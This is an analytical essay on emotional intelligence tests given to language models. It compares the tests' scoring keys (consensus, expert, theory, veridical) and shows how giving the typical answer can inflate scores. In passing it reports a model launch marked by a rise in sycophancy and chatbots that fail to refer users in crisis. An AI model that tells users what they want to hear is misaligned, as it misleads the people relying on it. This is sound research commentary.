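# Consensus-scored emotional intelligence tests and typical answers from language models

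## Ability tests of emotional intelligence and two accounts of a model's score

Ability tests of emotional intelligence use problems with scored answers to measure how well people perceive, understand and manage emotions. Psychologists wrote these tests for people, but researchers now also give them to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) found that six models averaged 81% correct on five of these tests, compared with 56% for the original human samples. How to interpret such a score depends on what makes an answer correct.

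The psychologists MacCann and Roberts published the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU) in 2008, with all 42 questions in a supplement, *Assessing EI*. In one question, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answer is relief.

Most readers will have chosen relief easily. But joy is also defensible, since someone who has dreaded Monday mornings for two years may well be overjoyed. Alfonso might even feel regret if the supervisor was hard on everyone but had promised him a promotion. Alfonso is fictional, so nobody can ask him what he feels. The case for relief has to rest on most people choosing it, specialists choosing it, or a theory of emotion predicting it. Test authors have used all three criteria.

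MacCann and Roberts based the STEU's items and correct answers on Roseman's appraisal theory, in which an emotion results from how a person evaluates (appraises) an event. According to *Psychometric Properties and Criterion Validity of STEU-B and STEM-B in Chinese Context*, the theory derives 17 emotions from combinations of seven appraisal dimensions, including whether the event suits the person's motives, how certain it is and what caused it. Joy and relief both go with events that suit the person's motives, but joy comes from getting something wanted and relief from losing something unwanted. Hope requires an outcome that is still uncertain. Alfonso has lost a supervisor who was a burden, so the correct answer under the theory is relief. Two other STEU items have the same pattern and the same five options. In one, a woman called Eve has an irritating neighbour who moves away. The other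 has almost no story and describes an unwanted situation that becomes less likely or stops.

This gives the scoring key a basis that does not depend on a poll, but it assumes that the answer is the same whoever Alfonso is. That assumption is less safe for some items than for others. For *The Personalization Trap* (2025), nine annotators checked the STEU and a companion test for questions whose answers might reasonably vary with a person's demographic background. The researchers dropped every item that at least a fifth of the annotators had flagged, nine from each test.

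Relief is presumably also what most people would say, so a test-taker can get the mark either by reasoning through the appraisals or by giving the typical answer.

### What the tests measure

Researchers use the term emotional intelligence (EI) for two different things, which Mortillaro and Schlegel (2023) distinguish in *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement*. Ability EI is a set of cognitive skills, measured with tasks that have better and worse answers, so that the score captures the best a person can do. Trait EI belongs to personality research and is measured by asking people how far they agree with general statements about themselves, such as that they are good at calming others down. People can be sincerely wrong about how perceptive they are, and a language model's opinion of its own tact is even less informative. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional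 intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, built a new set of emotional tasks for models and chose the ability approach for much this reason. In their view, models lack subjective experience, so what remains to be measured is observable competence.

The best-known model of ability EI divides it into four areas. The newest version of the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, described in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025), covers them with twelve types of question. Perceiving emotions includes naming the emotion on a face in a short video. Connecting emotions, which the original model called facilitating thought, means relating them to other things, such as bodily sensations or the kind of task a person in a given mood will do well. Understanding emotions covers how feelings blend, intensify and change after an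 event. Managing emotions means finding an effective way to bring about an emotional result in oneself or others. Perception, understanding and management are the most common components of ability tests. Schlegel and colleagues gave their language models five written tests, two of understanding and three of regulation or management.

All five are situational judgment tests (SJTs), in which the taker reads about a situation and then chooses or rates possible responses. Each item has a *stem*, which describes the situation, a set of *options*, and an *answer key*, the rule for how much credit each answer earns. Alfonso's stem is a single sentence with one relevant fact. A stem in the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test runs to 100 words or more and describes urges, thoughts and physical reactions such as a racing heart. The taker picks the pair of emotion words that fits best. In six STEU items,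 the stem gives the emotion, such as Quan's surprise while talking with his wife, and the taker picks the most likely cause.

The question that follows each scenario differs from test to test, so "correct" means something slightly different in each. In the STEU, takers predict what someone is most *likely* to feel. In the companion test, the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), they choose the most *effective* action, which is closer to giving advice. In one STEM item, Surbhi starts a job where nobody is friendly, and the options are to have fun with his friends after hours, concentrate on his work, make an effort to talk to people, or leave. MacCann and Roberts warn takers in the instructions that the most effective response need not be the nicest one, or the one they would choose for themselves. In the management part of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, takers instead choose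 what they would most likely do, which is a statement of intent.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, made of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers train it in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes for AI systems in general. They first train the network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the connections, and over billions of examples the network learns grammar, facts and a great deal about how people talk about one another. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain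 of thought", before they answer.

No one needs to write a rule about supervisors or relief at any stage of training. That makes it hard to find out why a model picked relief, and Schlegel and colleagues list this opacity among the limitations of their study. The training leaves both possibilities open, because predicting human text and pleasing human judges prepare a model well to say what people usually say, while tasks with checkable answers reward working things out.

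### Two accounts of a correct answer

On the *typical-answer account*, a model scores well because it reproduces the answer that most people would give or endorse. Taimur Ijlal, an information security expert with no obvious standing in emotion research, put this concisely in Live Science's *New study claims AI 'understands' emotion better than us*, where he said that beating a human on such a test means the AI "gave the statistically expected answer more often".

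On the *reasoning account*, a model scores well because it works out the answer from the facts of the situation, even where most people would choose a different answer. In Alfonso's case, it would do roughly what Mortillaro and Schlegel expect of a skilled human, judging whether the event was unexpected, whether it helps or blocks what he wants, who was responsible, and whether he can cope. Mortillaro leaned towards this account in the University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, where he said the results reinforce the idea that models "have emotional knowledge and can reason about emotions". The journal article more carefully describes the models' responses as *consistent with* accurate knowledge about emotions, which is true on either account.

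Researchers have had a similar argument for several years about theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, attribute much of the disagreement to an ambiguity, since some researchers want to know whether models give the same answers as people and others want to know whether they use the same computation. They illustrate this with the mirror test, in which a child with a red dot on the forehead looks in a mirror. If the child reaches for the forehead, psychologists conclude that the child recognises the reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass, but researchers would learn nothing from this about mirrors or children. The reasoning account of an EI score does not require a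 model to use the same computation as people. It would still be true of a model that worked out Alfonso's feelings in a way no human does, provided the model based its answer on the facts of the case.

One way to decide between the two accounts would be to have the model explain its answers and then judge the explanations, but such judgments are unreliable. In a trial reported in *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about another person's appraisals, two human evaluators picked the best of several explanations for the same case. They agreed 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Patterns in the model's answers are more reliable evidence, but they can distinguish the two accounts only if the accounts predict different answers to some questions.

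The two accounts predict different answers when a decisive fact changes. Suppose Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor is leaving because the company is closing the branch, and Alfonso will lose his own job at the end of the month. Relief is no longer the obvious choice. A model that works from the facts should choose another option, while a model that matches the scene to a familiar one should still answer relief. If only Alfonso's name changes, the model that works from the facts should keep its original answer.

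People who read the longer stem would also move away from relief, so the typical answer changes, and a model that predicts people's answers well will change its answer too. A successful shift therefore counts against only a crude form of the typical-answer account, in which a stock scene prompts a stock answer. Failure is more informative, but Hu and colleagues caution that altered stories may require extra reasoning that has little to do with other minds, and that a model may fail for that reason.

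Items that most people get wrong distinguish the two accounts more clearly. On these items, the typical-answer account predicts that the model will choose the same wrong option as the majority, while the reasoning account predicts that it will answer correctly. In one of the nearly abstract STEU items, someone has suffered harm, blames it on the other person's bad character, and feels able to handle the situation. The answer that follows from Roseman's theory is contempt, but anger is also an option, and many test takers might well prefer it. If one theory of emotion is the only ground for calling the majority wrong, a critic can always reply that the majority is right and the theory is mistaken. A model could also have memorized the answers if its training data included MacCann and Roberts's supplement, which prints the correct alternatives in bold. On items where the majority is wrong,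 memorization would produce the same answers as reasoning.

Both accounts can apply to the same model. It may reason about some items and fall back on the usual answer for others, and the two activities overlap. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested only consensus prediction. They asked models to estimate the average rating that Americans would give to the appropriateness of 555 pairings of a behaviour and a place. Several models rated reading in church too low. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the models treated reading as a solitary pastime, while the human raters were thinking of hymns and scripture. If so, predicting the ratings well would have required working out what a person reading in church is probably doing. Even a model that only predicts consensus needs some understanding of situations,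 and whether that counts as a social ability is a separate question.

### Why the difference matters

People already cite these scores as evidence that models are fit for work with people. Schlegel and colleagues take theirs as support for using models in healthcare (including mental health chatbots), hospitality and customer service. In a post for general readers, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, they add caregiving robots. The University of Geneva's statement lists education, coaching and conflict management, provided that experts use and supervise the system. Such scores also appear in product news. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that xAI's model launched with top emotional intelligence scores and a marked rise in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One might expect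 that combination from a system that has learned which answers people endorse.

Part of the gap between test and job would remain on either account. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates predicting another's mental state from adapting one's own behaviour to that prediction, and the tests here involve only fixed answers about people described in writing. Reports on chatbots in use suggest that adapting is harder than predicting. Nix (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. Dolan (2026) described chatbot therapy in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* as strong on empathy but inconsistent in fitting its techniques to the individual.

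How much the choice of account matters depends on the job. At a hotel's complaints desk, the typical answer may be enough, because most guests react in the usual way and an apology can make up for a wrong guess. In counselling, the client who most needs attention may be the one whose reaction is unusual, such as an Alfonso who is distraught that his unpleasant supervisor has gone. If a model earned its score by giving typical answers, the score is not evidence that it would notice this client.

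## Who decides the correct answer

A test taker can earn points for noticing this client only if the answer key credits answers that fit him. Test authors have used five kinds of key. A *consensus key* comes from the answers of a large group, an *expert key* from the answers of specialists, a *target key* from the person the item describes, and a *theory key* from a psychological theory. For a *veridical key*, a panel of experts consults research, discusses each item and drops the ones it cannot settle. Anyone who scores well against a consensus key has, by definition, given popular answers. With the other four, a taker can in principle score well while disagreeing with the majority, depending on how far the key departs from popular opinion.

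### Consensus keys

Researchers make a consensus key by giving the test to a large sample, called the norm group, and scoring each answer by the share of the group that chose it. Brackett and Salovey (2006) report in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the Mayer-Salovery-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT)* that the norm group for the original MSCEIT had over 5,000 people. If 71% of the group see a moderate amount of sadness in a face, a test taker who gives the same answer gets 0.71 of a point.

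A physics exam would not be scored by consensus, because common beliefs can be wrong. In *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (2001), Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, who created the test, gave the example of the belief, common at least among young children, that heavier objects fall faster. They argued that emotions are different because emotional information concerns how people relate to one another, and people have had a very long time to develop a shared understanding of it, such as that fear goes with threat and anger with a blocked goal. On this view, someone who does not know how most people would react to an event is missing part of what the emotion means.

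Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005), in *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*, made a more general case. They imagined someone writing a vocabulary test for American colonists before Noah Webster had compiled his dictionary. The test writer would need to know what counts as a good definition of "hickory", and whether a patch of flowers is an acceptable meaning of "bed". Professors at Oxford and Cambridge would be the obvious experts, but they might favor academic usage and resist American words. Legree and colleagues would rather survey a broad sample of educated speakers. They think emotional intelligence is in the same position, because people know a lot about it but have no reference book to check that knowledge against.

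The analogy suits some questions better than others. Usage determines what "hickory" means, so most speakers can hardly be wrong about it. But whether Surbhi will make friends at his new job by talking to people depends on his colleagues, so the majority's answer can be wrong.

For questions of this second sort, Legree and colleagues rely on a statistical argument. Novices make large errors because each bases an opinion on a few experiences, some barely relevant. But their experiences differ, so their errors should largely cancel when researchers average their answers. The mean answer of several hundred novices may then be close to the mean answer of a few experts, whose individual answers cluster more tightly around it. The same reasoning explains why agreeing with others can be a sign of knowledge. If the answers of persons A and B correlate with the truth at *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>,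 their answers correlate with each other at *r*<sub>A</sub> × *r*<sub>B</sub>. Two people whose answers each correlate with the truth at 0.5 will correlate with each other at 0.25, while two at 0.9 will correlate at 0.81.

That formula holds only if the two people's answers have nothing in common except the truth. If they also share a mistake, they will agree for that reason too, and averaging more people's answers will not remove it. Mayer and colleagues gave a possible example in their 2001 paper. Asked why Billy beat up Bobby, most people would probably say that Billy was unhappy about himself. But some research suggests that bullies tend to have high self-esteem, so the better answer may be that Billy felt very good about himself.

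Evidence from outside emotion research is fairly favorable to consensus keys. For a test of military leadership, Legree and colleagues compared a key based on the answers of 355 West Point cadets with one based on those of 50 lieutenant colonels, who had served for 18 years on average. The two keys correlated at .96. The colonels outscored even the top quarter of the cadets, and Legree and colleagues conclude that a key made by beginners can identify people who know more than they do. In another study, soldiers rated how much a driver should slow down in conditions such as snow, worn tyres or a family quarrel about money. Those whose ratings were closer to the group's average had caused slightly fewer crashes, with correlations between −.11 and −.20. The effect is small, but crashes are an objective outcome. The items about driving while upset, stressed or ill predicted them best.

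Legree and colleagues also say the method should fail when errors are systematic, information has reached only some people, or groups are divided. Questions about emotions can meet any of these conditions.

The psychologists Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews, who criticized the early tests, suggested in 2001 that a consensus score might measure conformity. If so, an artist would lose marks for expressing a feeling in an original way. Mayer and colleagues answered that agreeing with others on a correct answer is different from having a conventional mind. Readers who understand a passage also agree about its main point, and an original writer still has to know how readers will react. This seems right about the artist, but a test taker who is right about Billy still gets less credit than the people who are wrong.

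### Expert keys

An alternative to consensus scoring is to have people who study emotions choose the correct answers. An early expert key, for the MSCEIT's predecessor, the Multifactor Emotional Intelligence Scale (MEIS), came from two of the test's developers. When Roberts and colleagues scored test takers with this key and with a consensus key, the overall scores correlated at only .48, and the general factors extracted from the two sets of scores correlated at .26. If two keys disagree that much, at least one of them must be poor. Mayer and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the small panel, since individual experts are unreliable.

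The expert key for the MSCEIT comes from 21 members of the International Society for Research on Emotions, who answered the items individually. A test taker's credit for an answer is the share of these experts who chose it, so the expert key still measures consensus, but among a smaller and better-informed group. *Measuring Emotional Intelligence With the MSCEIT V2.0* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2003) compared the experts with 2,112 members of the norm group. Legree and colleagues report that the two groups' keys correlated at .91, and people's scores under them at .98. (Brackett and Salovey give .91 for the scores, but that figure seems to belong to the keys.) The experts also agreed with one another more than non-experts did. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was .43, compared with .31 and .38 in two non-expert samples.

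Career researchers and an untrained public gave much the same answers. This can be read as support for both scoring keys, because such agreement would be odd if the questions had no correct answers. The experts' answers centred on roughly the same point but varied less, as the argument about novices predicts.

The experts' agreement with the general public can also be read as a sign that they were repeating common opinion. Emotion researchers are members of the public too, and if nobody has studied the subject of an item, they have little more to go on than anyone else. The test's developers came close to conceding this in 2001, when they wrote that people become experts on emotions to some extent "by studying the group consensus". They added that a claim like the one about Billy would trouble emotion researchers more than a similar correction would trouble physicists, partly because psychologists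 have so often reversed their findings.

Both readings predict the correlation, so it cannot show which is right. Mayer and colleagues found that the experts' extra agreement was greatest where research gives clearer answers, as with emotions in faces, which is some evidence that the experts were drawing on research. But this does not show that they corrected the public, because experts can agree more strongly with one another while choosing the same answer as the public. Showing correction would require items on which experts and the public choose differently, along with independent evidence of who is right.

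The .98 is also less informative than it looks. Scores add up credit over 141 items, so two keys can differ on a number of items and still rank people almost the same way. The keys correlate at .91, which leaves about a sixth of the variation in one unexplained by the other, and any items that could be used to distinguish insight from popularity are in that sixth.

The STEM, a test of emotion management, also has an expert key, according to Schlegel and colleagues. Expert judgment may be harder to justify here than with faces. Haag, Bellinghausen and Jilinskaya-Pandey (2021), in *QEPro*, cite several critics of expert keys, including the psychometrician Maul, and note that such keys are most problematic for abstract skills such as regulating emotions.

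### Target keys

The natural person to ask about a feeling is the person who had it. The MEIS included a target key, in which the correct answer was the feeling reported by the person in the photograph. Only a target key would give a test taker credit for seeing that a particular Alfonso is distraught when most people in his place would be relieved.

In their 2025 paper, Mayer and colleagues give two reasons why test authors dropped target scoring. First, it works only for some questions. The target, such as a person in a photograph, can report what they felt, but can't determine which emotions combine to form a more complex one or which of four actions would have worked best. Second, some targets react in unusual ways, which makes their reports less useful as an answer key.

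The complaint about odd targets is reasonable for a short stem. If Alfonso is distraught and nothing in the stem suggests it, a perceptive test taker will miss the answer and a careless one may guess it. If a longer stem included clues to his state of mind, his unusual reaction would make a fair and more useful question, at least for choosing a counsellor. A key based on the target's own report also contains errors, because people misreport their feelings out of politeness or because they don't know them very well, but it at least concerns the person the question is about.

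### Theory keys

With a theory-based key, test developers decide the correct answers before anyone takes the test. The STEU, for example, takes its key from Roseman's appraisal theory. *New approaches to measuring emotional intelligence*, the thesis that introduced the STEU and the STEM, argues that such a key makes it clearer what a score means. It also warns that giving credit in proportion to how many people in a group chose an answer may itself affect scores and hide how tests relate to one another and to general intelligence.

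The management part of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo) has a scoring key based on conflict management theory, which doesn't always favor the nicest response. Each of its 20 items describes a colleague or client feeling a strong emotion, and the five options represent different ways of handling conflict: accommodating, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding. The theory specifies when each works best. In the version that Schlegel and colleagues describe, each strategy is correct in four items, so a test taker who always collaborates scores 20%, no better than guessing.

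In one item, a colleague you get along with very well has lost his job and starts to cry while telling you that you will take over his projects. You have a meeting in ten minutes. You could listen until he has calmed down a little and risk being late, or cancel the meeting and take him for coffee. You could also tell him the meeting is extremely important and offer to talk another day, bring him along to plan the handover, or cancel and start on the handover at once. Many people will be drawn to taking him for coffee. Under the theory, the answer depends on the circumstances, which here presumably include how soon the meeting is and how well you get along.

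The regulation part of the same test also has a theory key, but test takers need to pay much less attention to circumstances. They choose two of four thoughts they might have in a difficult situation at work. Two always represent strategies that researchers class as adaptive, such as acceptance or putting things into perspective, and two represent maladaptive ones, such as rumination or self-blame. Anyone who has learned which strategies belong to each group can answer without reading about the situation. In one item, you have completed an important project and your boss is unhappy that you neglected the others. The two correct answers are to think that bosses are never fully satisfied and to think about the client's praise. Thinking that you should have been better organised counts as self-blame and scores no points, although it might be the most useful of the four thoughts if you really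 did neglect the other projects.

The Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test for blended emotions (GEMOK-Blends) counts as correct the pair of emotion words whose typical pattern of cues best matches the stem. Schlegel and colleagues describe these patterns as derived from both theory and data. If the data come from how people use emotion words, then common opinion indirectly influences this answer key too.

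Haag and colleagues also used theory-based keys for QEPro, their test for French-speaking managers, and drew both the right and the wrong options from research on emotion and management. They object that consensus keys equate the majority's opinion with the right answer. They think popularity can help identify a bad answer but is too imprecise for delicate social questions.

Mayer and colleagues point out that researchers will not all agree on which theory is best, and that psychological theories tend to fit the data well but imperfectly. A key based on a theory will therefore mark some wrong answers as correct and penalise test takers who know better.

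### The veridical key of the MSCEIT 2

Mayer and colleagues dropped both of the MSCEIT's scoring keys when they revised it as the MSCEIT 2. They took up a suggestion from Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews, who had criticized their work in 2001, to score emotional tests more like established intelligence tests. Those tests also rely on human judgment. For the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, for example, the developers had to agree on how good various definitions of a word were before they could score the vocabulary questions.

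Mayer and colleagues wrote 159 items based on emotion research, then recruited eight psychologists who had published in the area. The four women and four men came from universities in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. Each received four scoring manuals, one for each area of the test, which summarised the relevant literature in 12 to 22 pages. Using these manuals, the panel members gave every answer option full credit, no credit or, on some items, partial credit. The researchers compiled the marks, and the panel discussed its disagreements, with four members meeting in Toronto for the final stages. For the first MSCEIT, 21 experts had only answered the questions, each working alone.

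The argument that errors cancel assumes that people make them independently, but eight people who have discussed an item no longer hold independent opinions. A confident member can persuade the others of a wrong answer. Mayer and colleagues evidently think discussion is worth this risk, since panel members can point one another to evidence, or to a reading of the item that nobody else had considered.

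The plan was also to remove items on which the experts could not agree. After a pilot study, the research team flagged eight items as apparently mis-scored, unclear or badly worded, and the panel discarded six of them, under 4% of the total. Removing so few items is unlikely to have left a test only of things that everybody agrees on anyway.

The larger cuts came afterwards, and most were statistical. The team went from 153 items to 111 mainly by dropping those only weakly related to overall performance, and further rounds brought the test down to 83. These cuts are more likely to have favoured agreement. If an item's keyed answer is correct but surprising, and most people who do well on the rest of the test miss it, the item will be weakly related to the total score and will probably be dropped. Legree and colleagues had noticed that selecting items for ordinary tests by their statistics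 in effect creates a consensus among the takers. Some changes worked the other way. Six of the items flagged for removal in the last round were too easy, and the team had already made the video questions harder by withdrawing partial credit.

Many people miss questions on the final test. In a norm group of 3,000 Americans and Canadians, the average score was 67% of the highest score anyone achieved. Since each of the 83 items is worth up to two points, that is about 58% of the points available. For understanding emotions, the average is 51%. These averages do not show how many items have a popular wrong answer. For example, the average would be 58% if 58% of people chose the keyed answer on every item, even though the majority would then be right every time.

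There is one hint that the panel's key can differ from a common answer. On questions about how a change of mood affects what a person should work on next, some test takers favoured a pleasant mood whatever the question. The researchers attributed this to a habit of positive thinking and changed neither the items nor the key.

Making the answer key by discussion instead of voting may affect how people rank less than one would expect from the work involved. When 221 people took both versions of the test, their total scores correlated at .69 after statistical corrections. Their scores for understanding emotions correlated at .93, even though virtually all the items were new, so in this area, at least, the two keys put people in much the same order.

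### Keys in tests built for language models

Researchers who build emotional tests for language models must also choose who decides the correct answer. *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a consensus key for its 40-item test, the Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding (SECEU). Test takers divide ten points among four emotions that a character might feel, and the correct answer is the average division given by 541 university students. Wang and colleagues justify this scoring by citing Legree and colleagues on the collective knowledge of groups.

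Legree and colleagues wanted a broad range of adults, whose varied experience would cover what any one person had missed, but the students whose answers set the key were between 17 and 30, with an average age of 22. In one item, Aunt Li has taken good care of her health and learns that she has a tumour with little chance of a cure. The key gives 3.45 points to desperation and between 2 and 2.4 each to fear, helplessness and sadness. Few 22-year-olds can know from experience whether those scores are right, and if the students share a misconception about serious illness in later life, the key includes it.

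As a check, Wang and colleagues gave the test to three people known for their high emotional intelligence, and each came closer to the students' average than at least 73% of the students did. This resembles the MSCEIT comparison, though it is much smaller, and it can be interpreted in the same two ways.

Paech (2023), in *EQ-Bench*, kept the four emotion ratings but did not score them against a crowd's answers. He suspected that scoring against the average of human answers makes it hard to measure understanding much better than the average person's. As evidence, he noted that Curie, an early and weak OpenAI model, had scored above the human average on the SECEU. In the original version of EQ-Bench, GPT-4 wrote the dialogues and the benchmark's human creators set the reference answers using their own best interpretation. In one dialogue, a critic called Brandon brushes off an artist's complaint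 that his reviews shatter lives. A sample reference answer gives 5 points to dismissive, 4 to confident, 1 to offended and 0 to empathetic.

EQ-Bench's answer key is closest to an expert key, although nothing established its creators as experts, and the two-author key for the MEIS is not an encouraging precedent. Paech acknowledges this limitation but defends the approach because EQ-Bench separates strong models from weak ones. This means that stronger models tend to read the dialogues as Paech does, which is only partly reassuring, because we would expect the same result whether his readings were sensible or merely typical.

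### Which tests have which key

Published descriptions of the keys sometimes conflict. Haag and colleagues list the STEU among tests with consensus and expert keys, and the STEM among those with theory keys. Schlegel and colleagues instead describe the STEM's key as based on expert judgment and the STEU's as based on appraisal theory. The thesis that introduced both tests supports Schlegel and colleagues on the STEU, and the table follows their account.

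| Test | Kind of key | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| MSCEIT | Consensus or expert | Norm group of over 5,000, or 21 emotion researchers |
| MSCEIT 2 | Veridical | Eight psychologists, with research manuals and discussion |
| STEM | Expert | Experts' view of the most effective action |
| STEU | Theory | Roseman's appraisal theory |
| GEMOK-Blends | Theory | Cue patterns from theory and data |
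| GECo Regulation | Theory | Strategies classed as adaptive or maladaptive |
| GECo Management | Theory | Conflict management theory |
| SECEU | Consensus | Mean ratings of 541 students |
| EQ-Bench (2023 version) | Closest to expert | Its creators' own interpretation |

Schlegel and colleagues gave language models five tests: the STEM, the STEU, GEMOK-Blends and the two GECo subtests. None of them has a consensus key, so it is a mistake to dismiss the models' high scores by saying that the tests define the correct answer as the popular one. A model could still have earned many of the marks with popular answers, because experts and theories often favour the option that most people choose. Checking this requires data on what people chose for each item. The SECEU needs no such check, because it measures only how close an answer is to the human average.

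## What each scoring rule rewards

The SECEU gives more credit to answers closer to the human average, which is one of three common ways to score a test using a norm group's answers. Here, *p*<sub>j</sub> is the share of the group that chose option *j*, and *m* is the group's mean rating on a rating question.

- Proportion scoring gives *p*<sub>j</sub> points to anyone who chooses option *j*.
- Mode scoring gives 1 point for the modal answer, the option with the largest *p*<sub>j</sub>, and 0 for any other.
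- Distance scoring gives a rating *x* a penalty of |*x* − *m*|, or in some versions (*x* − *m*)², and the lowest total penalty wins.

Under all three rules, a test taker gets the highest possible score by giving the group's modal answer, or its mean rating, on every item. The modal answer earns the largest *p*<sub>j</sub>, and it is the only answer that earns anything under mode scoring. A rating equal to the mean has a penalty of zero. Someone who understands emotions better than the group can at most match this score, and only by agreeing with the group.

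### How large the advantage is

*Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests* (Barchard and Russell, 2006) describes a hypothetical item that shows a face. In the norm group, 5% call the face happy, 60% sad, 20% scared and 15% angry.

Under proportion scoring, a member of the norm group picked at random has a 5% chance of having earned 0.05, a 60% chance of having earned 0.60, and so on. The expected score is therefore

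0.05² + 0.60² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.425.

On a test of 20 such items, the average person gets 8.5 points and the modal answerer gets 12. How unusual a score of 12 is depends on how much people's scores vary. The standard deviation on one item is the square root of Σ*p*<sub>j</sub>³ − (Σ*p*<sub>j</sub>²)², or 0.217. If people's answers to different items are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 0.217 × √20, or 0.97. The modal answerer is then 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one person in 27,000 would match that score by choosing the most common answer on all 20 items.

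Real scores spread more widely than this because people who read one face well tend to read the next one well too. If scores on any two items correlate at 0.1, which would give the test a reliability of about 0.69, the standard deviation rises to 1.65 and the lead falls to 2.1 standard deviations, though the score is still the highest the test allows.

Mode scoring gives much the same result. Someone who always picks the most common answer gets all 20 points, while the average person gets 12. If the items are independent, that gap is 3.7 standard deviations. Under either rule, a person with a copy of the poll results would get the top score without looking at the faces.

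A driving test that Legree and colleagues gave to soldiers illustrates distance scoring. On average, the soldiers thought that a driver who is upset with the family over money should slow down by 8.4 miles per hour, with a standard deviation of 5.3. Someone who answers 8.4 has no error. If the soldiers' answers roughly followed a bell curve, they missed their own mean by about 4 miles per hour on average. Over 20 independent items like this, a person who always gives the mean rating would score 5.9 standard deviations better than the average person (again, less in practice). The lead is larger than under proportion scoring because hardly anyone answers exactly at the mean, whereas 60% of people call the face sad.

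Scoring answers by their distance from the group's mean can also reward an answer that nobody in the group gave. If half the group rate a character's anger at 1 and the other half rate it at 5, the mean is 3. A test taker who answers 3 gets a perfect score, while everyone in the group is two points off.

Legree and colleagues list some variants that adjust for people's rating habits. One standardises each person's ratings before measuring distance, because some people use only part of the scale. Another correlates a person's ratings with the group's means, so someone who rates everything exactly two points above those means still gets a perfect 1. These changes are sensible, but a test taker who submits the group's means still gets the top score.

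### Contested items hardly count

In *Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests*, MacCann, Roberts and colleagues (2004) compared five consensus rules on 102 people's answers to two parts of the MSCEIT, Faces and Designs. The rules were proportion, mode, distance, and one variant each of mode and distance. Proportion and mode scoring were the most promising. According to Barchard and Russell, only these two rules gave scores that seemed to measure a single thing and correlated as they should with related measures.

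In a dissertation reviewing this literature, *An Investigation of Empirical Scoring Methods for Ability Measurement*, Jobmann (2018) reports that even with these two rules, MacCann and colleagues could not get scores that were both reliable and normally distributed. Proportion scores were adequately reliable but bunched together near the top. Mode scores were closer to a normal distribution but less reliable.

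The bunching follows from how proportion scoring weights items. On an easy item where answers split 90/4/3/3, the best answer earns 0.90 and the worst 0.03. On a contested item where they split 30/25/25/20, the best answer earns 0.30 and the worst 0.20, so choosing well gains at most 0.10. One wrong answer on the easy item therefore loses more points than giving the worst answer to eight contested ones. The standard deviation of scores across respondents is about 0.26 on the easy item and 0.035 on the contested one.

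A test scored this way mostly measures whether people avoid answers that hardly anyone gives. That may be useful for finding people who have real trouble with emotions. It is much less useful for telling a good judge of emotions from an excellent one, because the items on which they would differ add little to the total. MacCann and colleagues tried to improve the scoring with the method of reciprocal averages, which adjusts the credit for each option to make the items as consistent with one another as possible. Jobmann describes the gain in reliability as slight and the resulting scores as not very different from the originals.

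### The modal-answer baseline

The five tests that Schlegel and colleagues gave to language models have expert or theory keys, so the modal answerer does not automatically get the top score. The modal answerer's score on such a test is still easy to calculate if someone has recorded what people chose. For each item, find the modal answer, look up the credit it earns under the test's own key, and average over the items:

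baseline = (1/*n*) × Σ (credit for the modal answer to item *i*).

If items are simply right or wrong, this is the share of items on which the modal answer is also the correct one.

Suppose a test has 20 items with four options each. On 16 of them, 60% of people choose the keyed answer. On the four harder items, only 20% choose the keyed answer, and 50% choose the same wrong option.

| Items | People choosing the keyed answer | Average person's points | Modal answerer's points |
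|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary items | 60% | 9.6 | 16 |
| 4 items with a popular wrong answer | 20% | 0.8 | 0 |
| All 20 | 52% | 10.4 (52%) | 16 (80%) |

The modal answerer beats the average person by 28 percentage points, or 2.6 standard deviations if the items are independent, without getting anything right that most people get wrong. Its lead comes from the 16 ordinary items, where people's scattered mistakes cancel out. On the other four, it makes the same mistake as half the group. The lead is expected because the comparison is between a group's pooled answers and one person's.

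Someone who works out each item and has an 80% chance of getting each one right could also score 80% on this test. On average, that person would get 12.8 of the ordinary items and 3.2 of the hard ones. The total is the same, and only the hard items clearly separate this person from someone who always gives the modal answer. Modal answers alone can't produce a score of 85%, but that score is only one point higher.

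As with the MSCEIT 2, the average human score is no substitute for the item data. An average of 52% is compatible with a baseline of either 100% or 5%. The baseline would be 5% if everyone got one of the 20 items right and, on each of the others, slightly under half chose the keyed answer and slightly over half chose the same wrong one. Real tests are presumably far from that extreme.

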